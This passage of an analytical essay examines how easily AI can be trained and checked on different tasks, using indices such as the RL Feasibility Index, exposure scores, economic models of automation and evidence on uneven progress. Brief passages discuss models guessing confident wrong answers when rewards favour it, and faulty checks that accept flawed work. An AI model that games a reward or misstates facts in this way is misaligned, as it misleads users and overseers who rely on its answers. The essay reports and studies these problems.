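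Developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, as Goodhart's law suggests they might have. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. Output rose mainly after each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise.

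However, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. He and his colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and maintenance problems, and that their checks don't measure the value of the added code. Nobody has a reason to reverse a feature that works, even if it is useless.

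The two studies are compatible because they measure different stages. Both found that AI greatly increased the number of pull requests. The steady rate of reversals suggests that much of the extra code works well enough to keep. The smaller rise in releases suggests that less of it reaches users as a new version. He and colleagues didn't measure releases, so the company they studied may have had the same bottleneck. But releases are also an imperfect measure, because a team that ships four versions a year could put twice as many features in each one without releasing more often.

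Review is a likely bottleneck. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and 46% on other changes, so AI authorship can't explain the whole decline. Larger changes also lower the rate, even if reviewers write as many comments as before.

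### Repairing the check

Developers can reply that a faulty check is a temporary problem, because once someone notices a failure, they can add a test or criterion for it and train again. This often works, as it did when Zhu and Choi repaired their database training data and reward. An extra check can also help while the model works. In the Remote Labor Index, a second agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, which improved the results.

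The work begins with finding the failures. If 1% of accepted results have a certain fault, a reviewer has to inspect about 300 results to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If one result in 10,000 has the fault, the reviewer has to inspect about 30,000. Training can make a fault easier to find, because a fault that raises the score becomes more common. But the reviewer still has to recognise it, which in the bathroom project required operating professional 3D software.

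Thorough checks are also expensive to run and, as with FrontierCode's, to write. Scale Labs still pays experts to grade every Remote Labor Index project because it considers automated grading unreliable. If three evaluators each spent 20 minutes on a project, grading one model on the 230 private projects would take 230 hours of their time. A developer can do that for an occasional test, but not for millions of training attempts. The check used in training therefore has to leave something out, and the developer has to keep comparing it with the thorough one as the model improves.

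Better tests of the booking program would not reveal that guests prefer to phone. The restaurant could find out by counting online bookings after launch, but that takes time, and bookings also depend on the food, the season and competition from nearby restaurants.

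## Attempts to rank tasks and occupations by verifiability

A ranking of work by how well it suits RLVR has to account for both how easily the results can be checked and how easily a model can practice. The table rates one typical task from each of six fields on six properties, from 0 (hardly at all) to 3 (fully). Five of the properties come from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The sixth is repeatability, meaning that a model can feasibly make many attempts from the same starting point. The ratings are rough judgments.

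| Typical task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: proving a formal statement | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software: fixing a bug | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Laboratory science: designing a compound that stops bacteria | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Machine learning research: inventing a training method | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
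| Law: arguing a case | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Management: choosing a strategy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The weakest point of mathematics is continuous reward, because an unfinished proof earns no partial credit in Lean. For software it is noise, because tests pass many changes that maintainers would reject and fail some changes that work.

Laboratory science is weakest on scalability, because a laboratory has to test each compound. Machine learning research is weakest on repeatability, because each attempt means training a model.

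Law and management score poorly in several columns, but their lack of repeatability is the hardest problem to overcome, because even a large set of old records can't show how a different decision would have turned out.

These ratings would change if different tasks were chosen. Checking legal citations, for example, would score far higher than arguing a case, so a useful ranking of occupations has to start from their individual tasks.

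### The RL Feasibility Index

Tomei and Klein Teeselink built such a ranking from O\*NET, the US database of occupations. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, judge how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning (RL) environment for each of 17,951 tasks from 894 occupations.

The model first classifies each task by whether it requires a physical body. A task that requires one scores 0, because the index covers only software environments. This step removed 43.9% of the scored tasks. The model then gives each remaining task a whole number from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, and must write a justification before each score.

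| Dimension | What earns a 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulability | The setting is already digital and very cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every instance of the task has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
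| Feedback | Detailed signals arrive at every step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task without clicking through screens | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | The task leaves a product that someone can grade by itself | 6.6 |

Only verification, feedback and tangible output are mainly about the check. The other five are mostly about how easily a model can practise the task, so the index measures more than verifiability. The formula is

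index = (average of the eight scores − 1) / 9 × 100

The index rescales each task's average score from a 1–10 scale to a 0–100 scale, so an average of 7 becomes (7 − 1)/9 × 100 = 66.7. The tasks that pass the physical test have a mean index of 52.0.

The model's score for a task also depends on the occupation. "Prepare reports" scores high for a statistical assistant, who mostly formats tables of numbers, but low for a chief sustainability officer, who has to weigh qualitative evidence and many people's views.

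The instructions tell the model to assume that training starts from a capable language model and to count methods plausible within five years, including rubrics and model judges. A task can therefore score well on verification even if nobody has built a reliable check for it yet.

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with more weight on the tasks that O\*NET rates as important. In practice the weights make almost no difference, and the amount of physical work matters much more because physical tasks score 0. If an occupation has six desk tasks that each score 60 and four physical tasks, all equally important, its score is 36.

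Data entry keyers score highest (76.1), followed by proofreaders (75.5), payroll clerks (75.2) and order clerks (74.3). Travel agents and tax preparers are also in the top ten. Forty-seven occupations score 0, including dishwashers and stonemasons. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations have the highest mean score (56.1), followed by office and administrative support (53.2) and business and finance (50.4). Construction has the lowest (7.6).

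Tomei and Klein Teeselink then matched the scores with 94.5 million job records from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. The mean score rises from 37.0 for entry-level jobs to 42.9 for mid-level jobs, then falls to 34.2 for executives. The mean score is highest in the eighth of ten wage groups.

But every job in these records gets the score of its occupation, so a trainee accountant and a senior one get the same score. The peak means that mid-level employees tend to work in higher-scoring occupations, but it doesn't show that they do the more trainable tasks within an occupation. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), which measures the effect of language models in general, avoids this limitation by using the tasks that individual workers say they do.

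### Time saved and ability to train

The most widely cited AI exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs for each O\*NET task without lowering quality. In the most common version, a task gets 1 if a language model alone would be enough, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that these scores reflect what models could do in early 2023 and people who use them don't always mention this.

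Across all tasks, GPT-4's exposure scores and the RL Feasibility Index correlate at 0.91. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed physical tasks from both measures, the correlation fell to 0.38. The correlation between the index and human raters' exposure scores fell from 0.85 to −0.10, or almost no relationship.

Physical work explains the drop in correlation. Both measures score dishwashers very low and office workers fairly high, which is enough to produce a high correlation even if they rank office workers differently. For desk work, the amount of time a language model could save is a weak predictor of how easily a developer could train one to do the job alone.

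Power plant operators and chief executives show that the jobs a language model can speed up may differ from the jobs that are easy to simulate and check. Operators watch instruments and adjust controls. They write little, so a language model saves them little time. But a simulator can reproduce much of their work, the possible actions are limited, and instruments quickly show whether an adjustment worked. Chief executives read and write a great deal, which a language model can speed up. But people disagree about what makes a good decision, and a developer can't realistically simulate a company along with its staff, customers and competitors.

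Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave out older technology such as rule-based software, so their index doesn't show how much of a power plant such software already runs. A high score for operators therefore doesn't mean that language models are the best way to automate their work.

Mental health counsellors also have low exposure and a high RL score by this comparison, even though Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the outcomes of psychotherapy as an example of something professionals dispute. "High" here means above the median occupation, and the median is only 28.9 because so many occupations are largely physical. Counsellors score just five to seven points above it, well below the mean for desk tasks.

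### Testing the index

No person scored the tasks, so the index depends on a language model's judgment, which can vary widely from one model to another. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same task descriptions and the exposure rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*. The average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%.

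Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* shows that AI models disagree about how exposed occupations are to AI. One model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Yin and colleagues found that the choice of model could change whether AI appeared to reduce employment. They also object that using AI to measure its own reach is circular.

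Tomei and Klein Teeselink checked their index by repeating the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The three models ranked occupations in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.965 to 0.971. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores, averaging 33.1 across occupations, compared with 29.0 for Gemini and 29.3 for Luna. The ranking therefore seems much more stable than the exposure labels, though the average score still depends on the model.

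Part of this stability comes from the index's design, since changing one of the eight scores by a point moves the index by only 1.4 points, while changing an exposure label by one category moves a task by half the scale. The correlations also include physical tasks, and the models agreed on at least 93.6% of decisions about which tasks were physical. The models may agree less on desk work alone, where the index and the exposure scores also agreed less. Models that agree can also all be wrong, as when the graders of mathematical proofs failed on the same 26.

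Weighting all eight dimensions equally is a more basic problem. Suppose a task scores 10 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification, because experts disagree about the result and there is nothing to inspect. Its average score is 8.875 and its index is 87.5, well above the average data entry task. Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that is easy to verify but impossible to simulate is no better for RL than the reverse. Their argument is reasonable, but it suggests that a task is only as trainable as its weakest dimension allows. An index based on the lowest score would give the example task 0.

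The ratings of the six fields have the same weakness. Inventing a training method scores 13 out of 18 in total, only one point less than proving a formal statement or fixing a bug. But a model can hardly practise inventing training methods, because the task scores 0 for repeatability.

Tasks that score very high on some criteria and very low on others may be rare. The eight scores mostly rise and fall together, and a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of their variation, so different weights might change the ranking only slightly. But this correlation also makes the index a poor tool for testing verifier's law. If AI takes over high-scoring occupations first, it will be hard to tell whether the reason was easy checking, easy simulation or repetitive work.

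No one has shown that the index predicts which work companies automate. The abstract of an earlier version by Tomei and Klein Teeselink described the rubric as "validated against confirmed deployment cases". The latest abstract leaves this out, and the paper lists validation against actual adoption as a next step. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* argues more generally that researchers can't know whether exposure scores are correct until they can compare the predictions with evidence.

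### Adding the cost of human checking

Even an accurate index of trainability would leave out prices, which economists have tried to add. Daron Acemoglu, for example, separates easy-to-learn tasks with objective verification from hard-to-learn tasks that require judgment in context, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026). Three newer models include more detail on what limits automation.

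In the model by Catalini and colleagues, a company considers whether having AI do a task costs less than a worker's wage, and whether checking the result costs less than the most it is willing to spend. The two answers together give four kinds of work.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a worker | AI does the work and people check it | AI can do the work, but people can't afford to check it |
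| AI is more expensive | People do the work, and others can check it | People do the work, and nobody can afford to check it |

More computing power makes AI cheaper, so tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Checking depends on people, and its cost is

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience

An expert with twice the experience can check the same work at half the cost if the wage is the same, but the company saves nothing if the wage also doubles.

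The most debatable assumption is that the whole delay before feedback counts as a cost. A programmer learns about a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years. Under the formula, a contract whose faults take ten years to appear costs 3,650 times as much to check as one whose faults appear in a day, even if a lawyer reads each in an hour. Catalini and colleagues argue that whoever approves the work carries the risk until the outcome is known. That risk is real, but it doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the delay.

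Unlike verifier's law, the model predicts that companies may use AI for work that nobody can afford to check, because AI is cheap and competitors are using it too. In the simplified version of the model, a long delay before the outcome is known makes a task harder to check but no harder to automate. If verifier's law is right, the delay should also make it harder to train AI on the task, so fewer tasks would end up in the dangerous top-right cell. Some still would, because AI can be trained to imitate legal advice, for example, without data on whether the advice worked.

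### Data from the work itself

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume that doing a task produces the data needed to automate it. Every unit of output adds to the task's stock of data, whether a person or a machine produced it. The productivity of AI at the task is then

productivity = f × data^η

where η is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. The factor f varies between tasks. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that one reason for a high f is that a task is easy to verify, so each unit of work yields more useful data.

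Suppose η is 0.5 and two tasks are identical except that one has half the f of the other. The task with the lower f needs four times as much data to reach the same productivity, since the square root of four is two. Poor verifiability therefore delays automation in this model, but more data can always make up for it.

Whether automation eventually reaches every task depends on how easily the economy can replace one task's output with another's. If substitution is hard, people have to keep doing the tasks with little data, and the data accumulates until AI can take over. If it is easy, production shifts towards tasks that AI already does well. Those tasks then gain more data, and the others may never have enough to be automated. With η at 0.5, the dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 2.

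The result changes if data from one task also helps with others. When chains of such transfer connect all the tasks, the model always ends in full automation, but a group of tasks that share a lot of useful data can advance much faster than the rest. The last tasks still take a long time to automate. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. In one such pattern, a share of 10% after ten years would fall to 5% after 20 and 2.5% after 40.

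These results depend on the strong assumptions that data never goes out of date and that productivity can rise without limit. Farboodi and colleagues also assume that economic productivity follows directly from a model's statistical error, which they call a "substantial" assumption. They acknowledge that developers currently hire experts to produce data for tasks that AI can't yet do, but expect this to be temporary.

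A larger difficulty is that output isn't always useful data. A law firm's archive may hold 10,000 settlement letters without showing which clients should have held out for more. In the model, such work has a low f and simply takes longer. But an AI may only learn to repeat the lawyers' mistakes, however many of these letters it reads.

### The fixed cost of automating a task

A company might leave a task to people even if AI could learn it and anyone could check the result, because automation would cost too much to set up. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around this fixed cost, which includes training or fine-tuning an AI model for the task.

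Suppose the setup costs $60,000, and each item costs $4 when a person does it and $1 when AI does. The company saves $3 per item, so it breaks even after 20,000 items. The task is equally easy to check at a company with 100,000 items a year and at one with 1,000, but the first recovers the setup cost in under three months and the second needs 20 years.

Lashkari and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, in which AI interprets images. They ran a fine-tuning experiment to estimate how the cost of training rises with the accuracy required, and matched the model to US companies' use of the technology in 2023. They project that by 2035, 23% of firms will use computer vision, and that these firms will account for 60% of employment. The adopters are mostly large firms because large firms can spread the cost over more work.

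In this model, scale explains about 63% of the differences between tasks in how well AI competes with people on cost. Lashkari and colleagues put the figure at about three quarters in the March 2026 draft, so the share depends on the details of the model. According to the draft, language models estimated how complex each task is and how much error it can tolerate, so the projection may share some of the weaknesses that Yin and colleagues found in exposure scores.

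A company can automate only part of a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) treat accuracy as something a company buys, and the cheapest choice may be a less accurate system that leaves part of the task to people. An insurer might automate routine claims and send unusual ones to a clerk, even if a program could check both kinds equally well.

General language models may also make the fixed cost less important than it was for computer vision, because one model can do many tasks without separate training. But a company still has to connect the model to its own records and build checks for its own rules. Payroll clerks rank third on the RL Feasibility Index, yet a firm with 15 employees could not justify spending $60,000 to automate its payroll. A software company could spend that once and sell the result to thousands of small firms, if their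 payrolls are similar enough for the same system and checks to work in all of them.

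## What the ranking predicts about uneven automation

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In November, Google researchers published a photograph of coffee mugs that models from several companies failed to count. People call this unevenness jagged automation. AI does better than experts at some tasks and badly at others that people find no harder. If AI first masters the work that is easiest to check and practise, the ranking should explain much of this unevenness.

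### Predictions that could fail

Verifier's law sets no dates, but it supports several predictions about the order of events.

- **Checkable fields advance first.** This fails if AI improves faster at tasks that nobody can score cheaply than at similar tasks with a good check.
- **AI passes human experts in those fields,** because the reward depends on the result and not on copying a person. This fails if checkable skills level off near the human level.
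- **Other fields gain only by transfer,** meaning improvement on tasks that weren't trained on, caused by training on others. This fails if more text, imitation and preference training raise them just as fast.
- **A new check brings rapid gains.** This fails if developers train on a sound, repeatable check and the skill barely moves.

### Where the record fits

Mathematics fits the first two predictions well. In 2024, AlphaProof needed days of search to solve three contest problems, and by late 2026 AI had settled several famous conjectures.

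Programming also fits this prediction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the tests that the original passed. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how slow the original code was, but the comparison between models and people is fair because they all start from the same code.

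In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt thinks that models can complete software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's usual tasks, at the same 50% success rate, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. Length here means the working time a human would need. He had expected a factor of four. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours on METR's tasks, so a factor of 20 would mean 240 hours, or six working weeks.

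The usual explanation is that checks help developers train models. Greenblatt suspects that checks help much more while the model is working, because it can write tests, find its own mistakes and keep going. In his view, models are far better at tasks they can check themselves than at tasks only the developer can check, and only a little better at the latter than at tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, verifier's law identifies roughly the right tasks but overstates the role of training.

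Easily checked software tasks are also easy to divide. Someone who knows little about a large program can fix one failing test and leave the rest alone, so a big team of people who each stayed for a few days could probably also finish the program. Some of the factor of 20 may come from the tasks being easy to divide.

Greenblatt's trials suggest that agents' progress depends on good ideas as well as easy checking. His agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects. On an AI research task that was just as easy to check but already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas.

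Some evidence supports the prediction about new checks. Models clearly improved after training with Zhu and Choi's repaired check for database queries, and after practice in ThinkingBox's simulated support desks. But researchers are more likely to publish training runs that worked, and nobody has counted the new checks that weren't followed by any improvement.

A task can also become easier to check as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing an AI safety experiment in which two programs argue over what digit an image shows. Nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5 when judged as pass or fail, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. The post argues that the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, because the attempts were too bad for a check to distinguish better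 ones from worse ones. This is one task, and mostly coding, but it is a reason to distrust any rating of checkability that ignores what current models can do.

### Easy questions that models still miss

The photograph of the mugs comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which presents 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. In one, the model has to count the mugs without steam at the front of a picture, and in another it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

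AI solved research-level mathematics before it solved these questions, even though they would get nearly full marks in the ranking. Each has a known answer, a program can score it instantly, and a model can attempt it any number of times.

A defender of verifier's law could reply that the test can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. They could add that a score of 97% is close to solved, so training on similar pictures might remove the remaining errors. The second reply is plausible, but if it's right, the order of progress depends on what developers choose to train on as well as on what they could check.

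Facts are another awkward case. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions on many subjects, and a model can decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 therefore got 39 right, got about 49 wrong and declined about 12.

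The problem remains a year later. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy but has a hallucination rate of 59%.

The reward is probably at fault here. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing averages 0.2 and admitting ignorance scores 0. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model does better to decline. Both rewards use the same answer key. Differences between models also suggest that training choices are responsible. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published by the same firm in October 2026, put the rate at only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So a model can learn to guess even in a perfectly checkable field if its developer doesn't use the check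 to discourage guessing.

Greenblatt's distinction helps explain both exceptions. A developer can score a model's count of the mugs in a picture or its answer about a historical date, but a model working without tools can't check either answer. A coding agent, however, can test its code by running it. A ranking based on whether the model can check its own work would put code and formal proofs at the top, and questions about pictures and remembered facts much lower.

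### Rival explanations

Other explanations of uneven automation predict a similar pattern. Programming has good tests, a huge amount of public code and paying customers, so rapid progress in automating it can't show which of these matters most.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | Evidence that would separate it from verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant training text | Strength in code and mathematics, weakness with pictures | Results on checkable tasks that have little text about them |
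| Laboratories' commercial choices | Fast progress in coding | Gains per dollar of training in checkable fields with few customers |
| Missing context | Poor guesses about what an employer wants | A trial in which the model sees everything an employee has seen |
| Physical work | Little effect on dishwashers and stonemasons | Comparisons among desk tasks only |

Two results give weak evidence about why automation is uneven. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar games, where there is little text to learn from but winning is easy to check. Abundant text is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score with OpenAI's setup, though general skill at exploring may explain it just as well as checkability does. Models also mastered contest mathematics, which has few paying customers. That counts against a purely commercial explanation, although laboratories also value mathematics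 for publicity.

Missing context can't be the full explanation either. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model still produced a cluttered chart. But examples are only part of what an employee knows, and nobody seems to have tested a model with months of a company's messages, meetings and corrections in its working memory.

Physical work matters, since it accounts for most of the agreement between the RL Feasibility Index and older exposure scores, but it doesn't explain uneven automation among desk jobs. Some physical tasks are also easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether a robot has stacked the plates.

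A comparison that varied only verifiability would give the strongest evidence that it affects which tasks get automated. A developer could take two kinds of legal task with similar amounts of training text and similar value to customers, build a check for one, and use the same amount of computing on each. The laboratories have the means to do this, but they don't publish what they spend on each field.

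### Does training on checkable work carry over?

How much the ranking matters depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other tasks. According to Patel, the laboratories are mainly betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, will learn general skills such as recovering from errors and making progress on a vague assignment. He says whether this works is an open empirical question.

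Anthropic says that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has replied that harder-to-check skills improve less and may level off lower.

The two views are harder to tell apart than they sound. For example, two skills could both start at 2 points out of 100 and follow S-shaped curves with nearly the same early growth, even though one levels off at 100 and the other at 60.

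| Time | Skill that levels off at 100 | Skill that levels off at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 periods | 8 | 7 |
| After 4 periods | 25 | 21 |
| After 6 periods | 57 | 41 |
| After 8 periods | 84 | 54 |

With slightly noisy measurements, both skills would appear to follow the same curve through the first half of the table. Anthropic's observation that the curves haven't bent yet is therefore weak evidence about where they will end.

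Anthropic's "squishier" measures also include some tasks with results that can be tested. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude had to find out why. Nobody told it how, but it could test each setting and see whether the crash came back.

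In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between a known floor and ceiling, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the project had a numerical score throughout, people had chosen the problem, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic's best evidence about judgment comes from 129 moments in which a researcher had made a mistake. Different models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step, and a copy of Claude that knew how the session had ended compared each suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's move had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. A drop is expected because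 good moves are harder to beat, but models that rescue a session after a mistake could also disrupt one that was going well. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

Ord has a theoretical reason to expect limits. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives his estimate that an hour of RL provides a model with between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of learning to predict text. A model learning to predict text learns from every word, while a pass or fail at the end of a long attempt provides at most one bit. At that rate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most about 0.7 megabytes. That may be plenty to make a model use its existing skills more often, but it seems very little for learning a new profession.

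Greenblatt's experience also points towards weak transfer. He finds that models have quite bad taste and judgment in many domains, and that these improve substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. He thinks taste comes mostly from learning to predict text or from RL in the same field, and doesn't transfer well between fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly says that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Both accounts are impressions from heavy users rather than measurements.

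A proper test of transfer would be to train one copy of a model on checkable tasks, such as mathematics, and another directly on the harder-to-check skill, then compare how much each improves at that skill. If direct training added 20 points and training on mathematics added 2, the transfer rate would be 10%.

The closest published example is Tülu 3, whose RLVR stage improved its mathematics but barely changed its chat score. That suggests a transfer rate near zero, but the model is from 2024, its RLVR stage was short and narrow by current standards, and preference training may already have made the easy gains in chat.

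Training seems to transfer much better to similar tasks. Labels made with Lean helped a small model grade proofs written in ordinary language. Practice with awkward date pickers helped an agent on kinds of websites it had never seen. In both cases, the new task needed much the same skill as the old one. No published experiment shows that practice at coding makes a model better at a dissimilar task such as negotiating a lease.

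Long tasks may be a separate problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that models trained on short contexts can perform worse on long ones. Patel infers that skills learned on short jobs may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

### One step can hold up a job

Even a perfect ranking of tasks wouldn't show how easily whole jobs can be automated. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out that if AI can't be trusted with one step of a job, that step may hold up all the others. At Anthropic, for example, human review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes most of the company's code.

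Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit on how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If choosing a direction takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the job takes 0.05 + 0.95/10 = 0.145 of the original time, which makes it about 6.9 times as fast. If AI did everything else instantly, the job would still be only 20 times as fast.

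The order of the steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps, where a company can hand any unbroken run of steps, or chain, to AI. Suppose a report takes five steps of ten minutes each, and handing over a chain takes 12 minutes of instructions and checking. AI does three of the steps well and the other two badly, and each bad step takes 15 minutes to repair.

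| Arrangement of the steps | Cheapest plan | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A person does everything | 50 minutes |
| The three good steps come together | AI does those three | 12 + 20 = 32 minutes |
| Good and bad steps alternate | AI does all five | 12 + 30 = 42 minutes |

When good and bad steps alternate, handing the three good steps to AI separately would take 36 minutes on top of 20 minutes of manual work, which is longer than doing everything without AI. The company does best to let AI do all five steps, including the two that a person does better. A step that is hard to check can therefore go to AI because AI does the steps around it, while an easily checked step surrounded by human work may stay with people. Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in practice, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps on either side.

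### Jobs and adoption so far

If the ranking predicted automation, employment should fall first in occupations near the top. The figures so far can't show whether this is happening.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But exposure measures how much AI could help with a job, and among desk tasks it is only weakly related to how easily a developer could train a model to do them. A gap between exposed and unexposed jobs would look the same whether verifiability, abundant text or simple routine had caused it.

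Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. ThinkingBox showed that some call-centre work can be checked by comparing database records after each conversation. The work is also repetitive, done entirely by phone or keyboard, and recorded in millions of transcripts, so every explanation except physical work predicts that AI would reach it early.

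Data on who uses AI raise a different problem. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for.

Management, business, finance and computing occupations had the highest adoption. Clerical workers used AI less than exposure scores predict, possibly because of privacy rules, compliance or weaker technical skills. This pattern is nearly the reverse of the RL Feasibility Index, where data entry keyers and payroll clerks rank near the top and chief executives score low. The two are compatible because a manager who uses AI to tidy a memo can judge the result at a glance and hasn't automated anything.

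Bick and colleagues also found that exposure scores explain between 7% and 44% of the variation in adoption across tasks, depending on which score is used, and that no task had an adoption rate above 70%. People doing the same task often differ in whether they use AI for it, and checkability can't explain that difference because the task is equally checkable for all of them. Experience seems to explain some of it, because people who already use AI for one task are more likely to try it on others.

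To isolate the effect of verifiability, researchers would need to know when a good check for a task first became available, then follow employment in jobs that depend on that task and in similar jobs whose tasks lack a good check. No data set records those dates.

### What transfer means for forecasts

If transfer is strong, the ranking predicts only a short delay, with skills that nobody can check following mathematics and code by perhaps a few years. Forecasters could then extrapolate from benchmarks to most desk work. AI would also acquire the judgment that people now supply to AI research, which would speed up everything else. Anthropic leans toward this view and considers a stall unlikely, though it allows that more data and computing may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

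If transfer is weak, progress has to come field by field, and the cost of building environments matters a lot. The RL Feasibility Index covers roughly 10,000 tasks that don't require a body. At an illustrative $1 million each, environments for all of them would cost $10 billion. According to Patel, AI companies already spend billions of dollars on environments, so weak transfer alone needn't make automation slow. Automation would still be uneven, because many of those tasks differ from one employer to the next, and more spending wouldn't make it possible to rerun a lawsuit or a merger.

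Patel argued in December 2025 that short timelines for human-like AI are hard to reconcile with this spending. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he wrote, there is little point in teaching them to use spreadsheets in advance, and if they won't, human-like AI isn't close. A laboratory could answer that the environments pay for themselves in the meantime, or that practice in them makes a model competent enough to start learning on the job.

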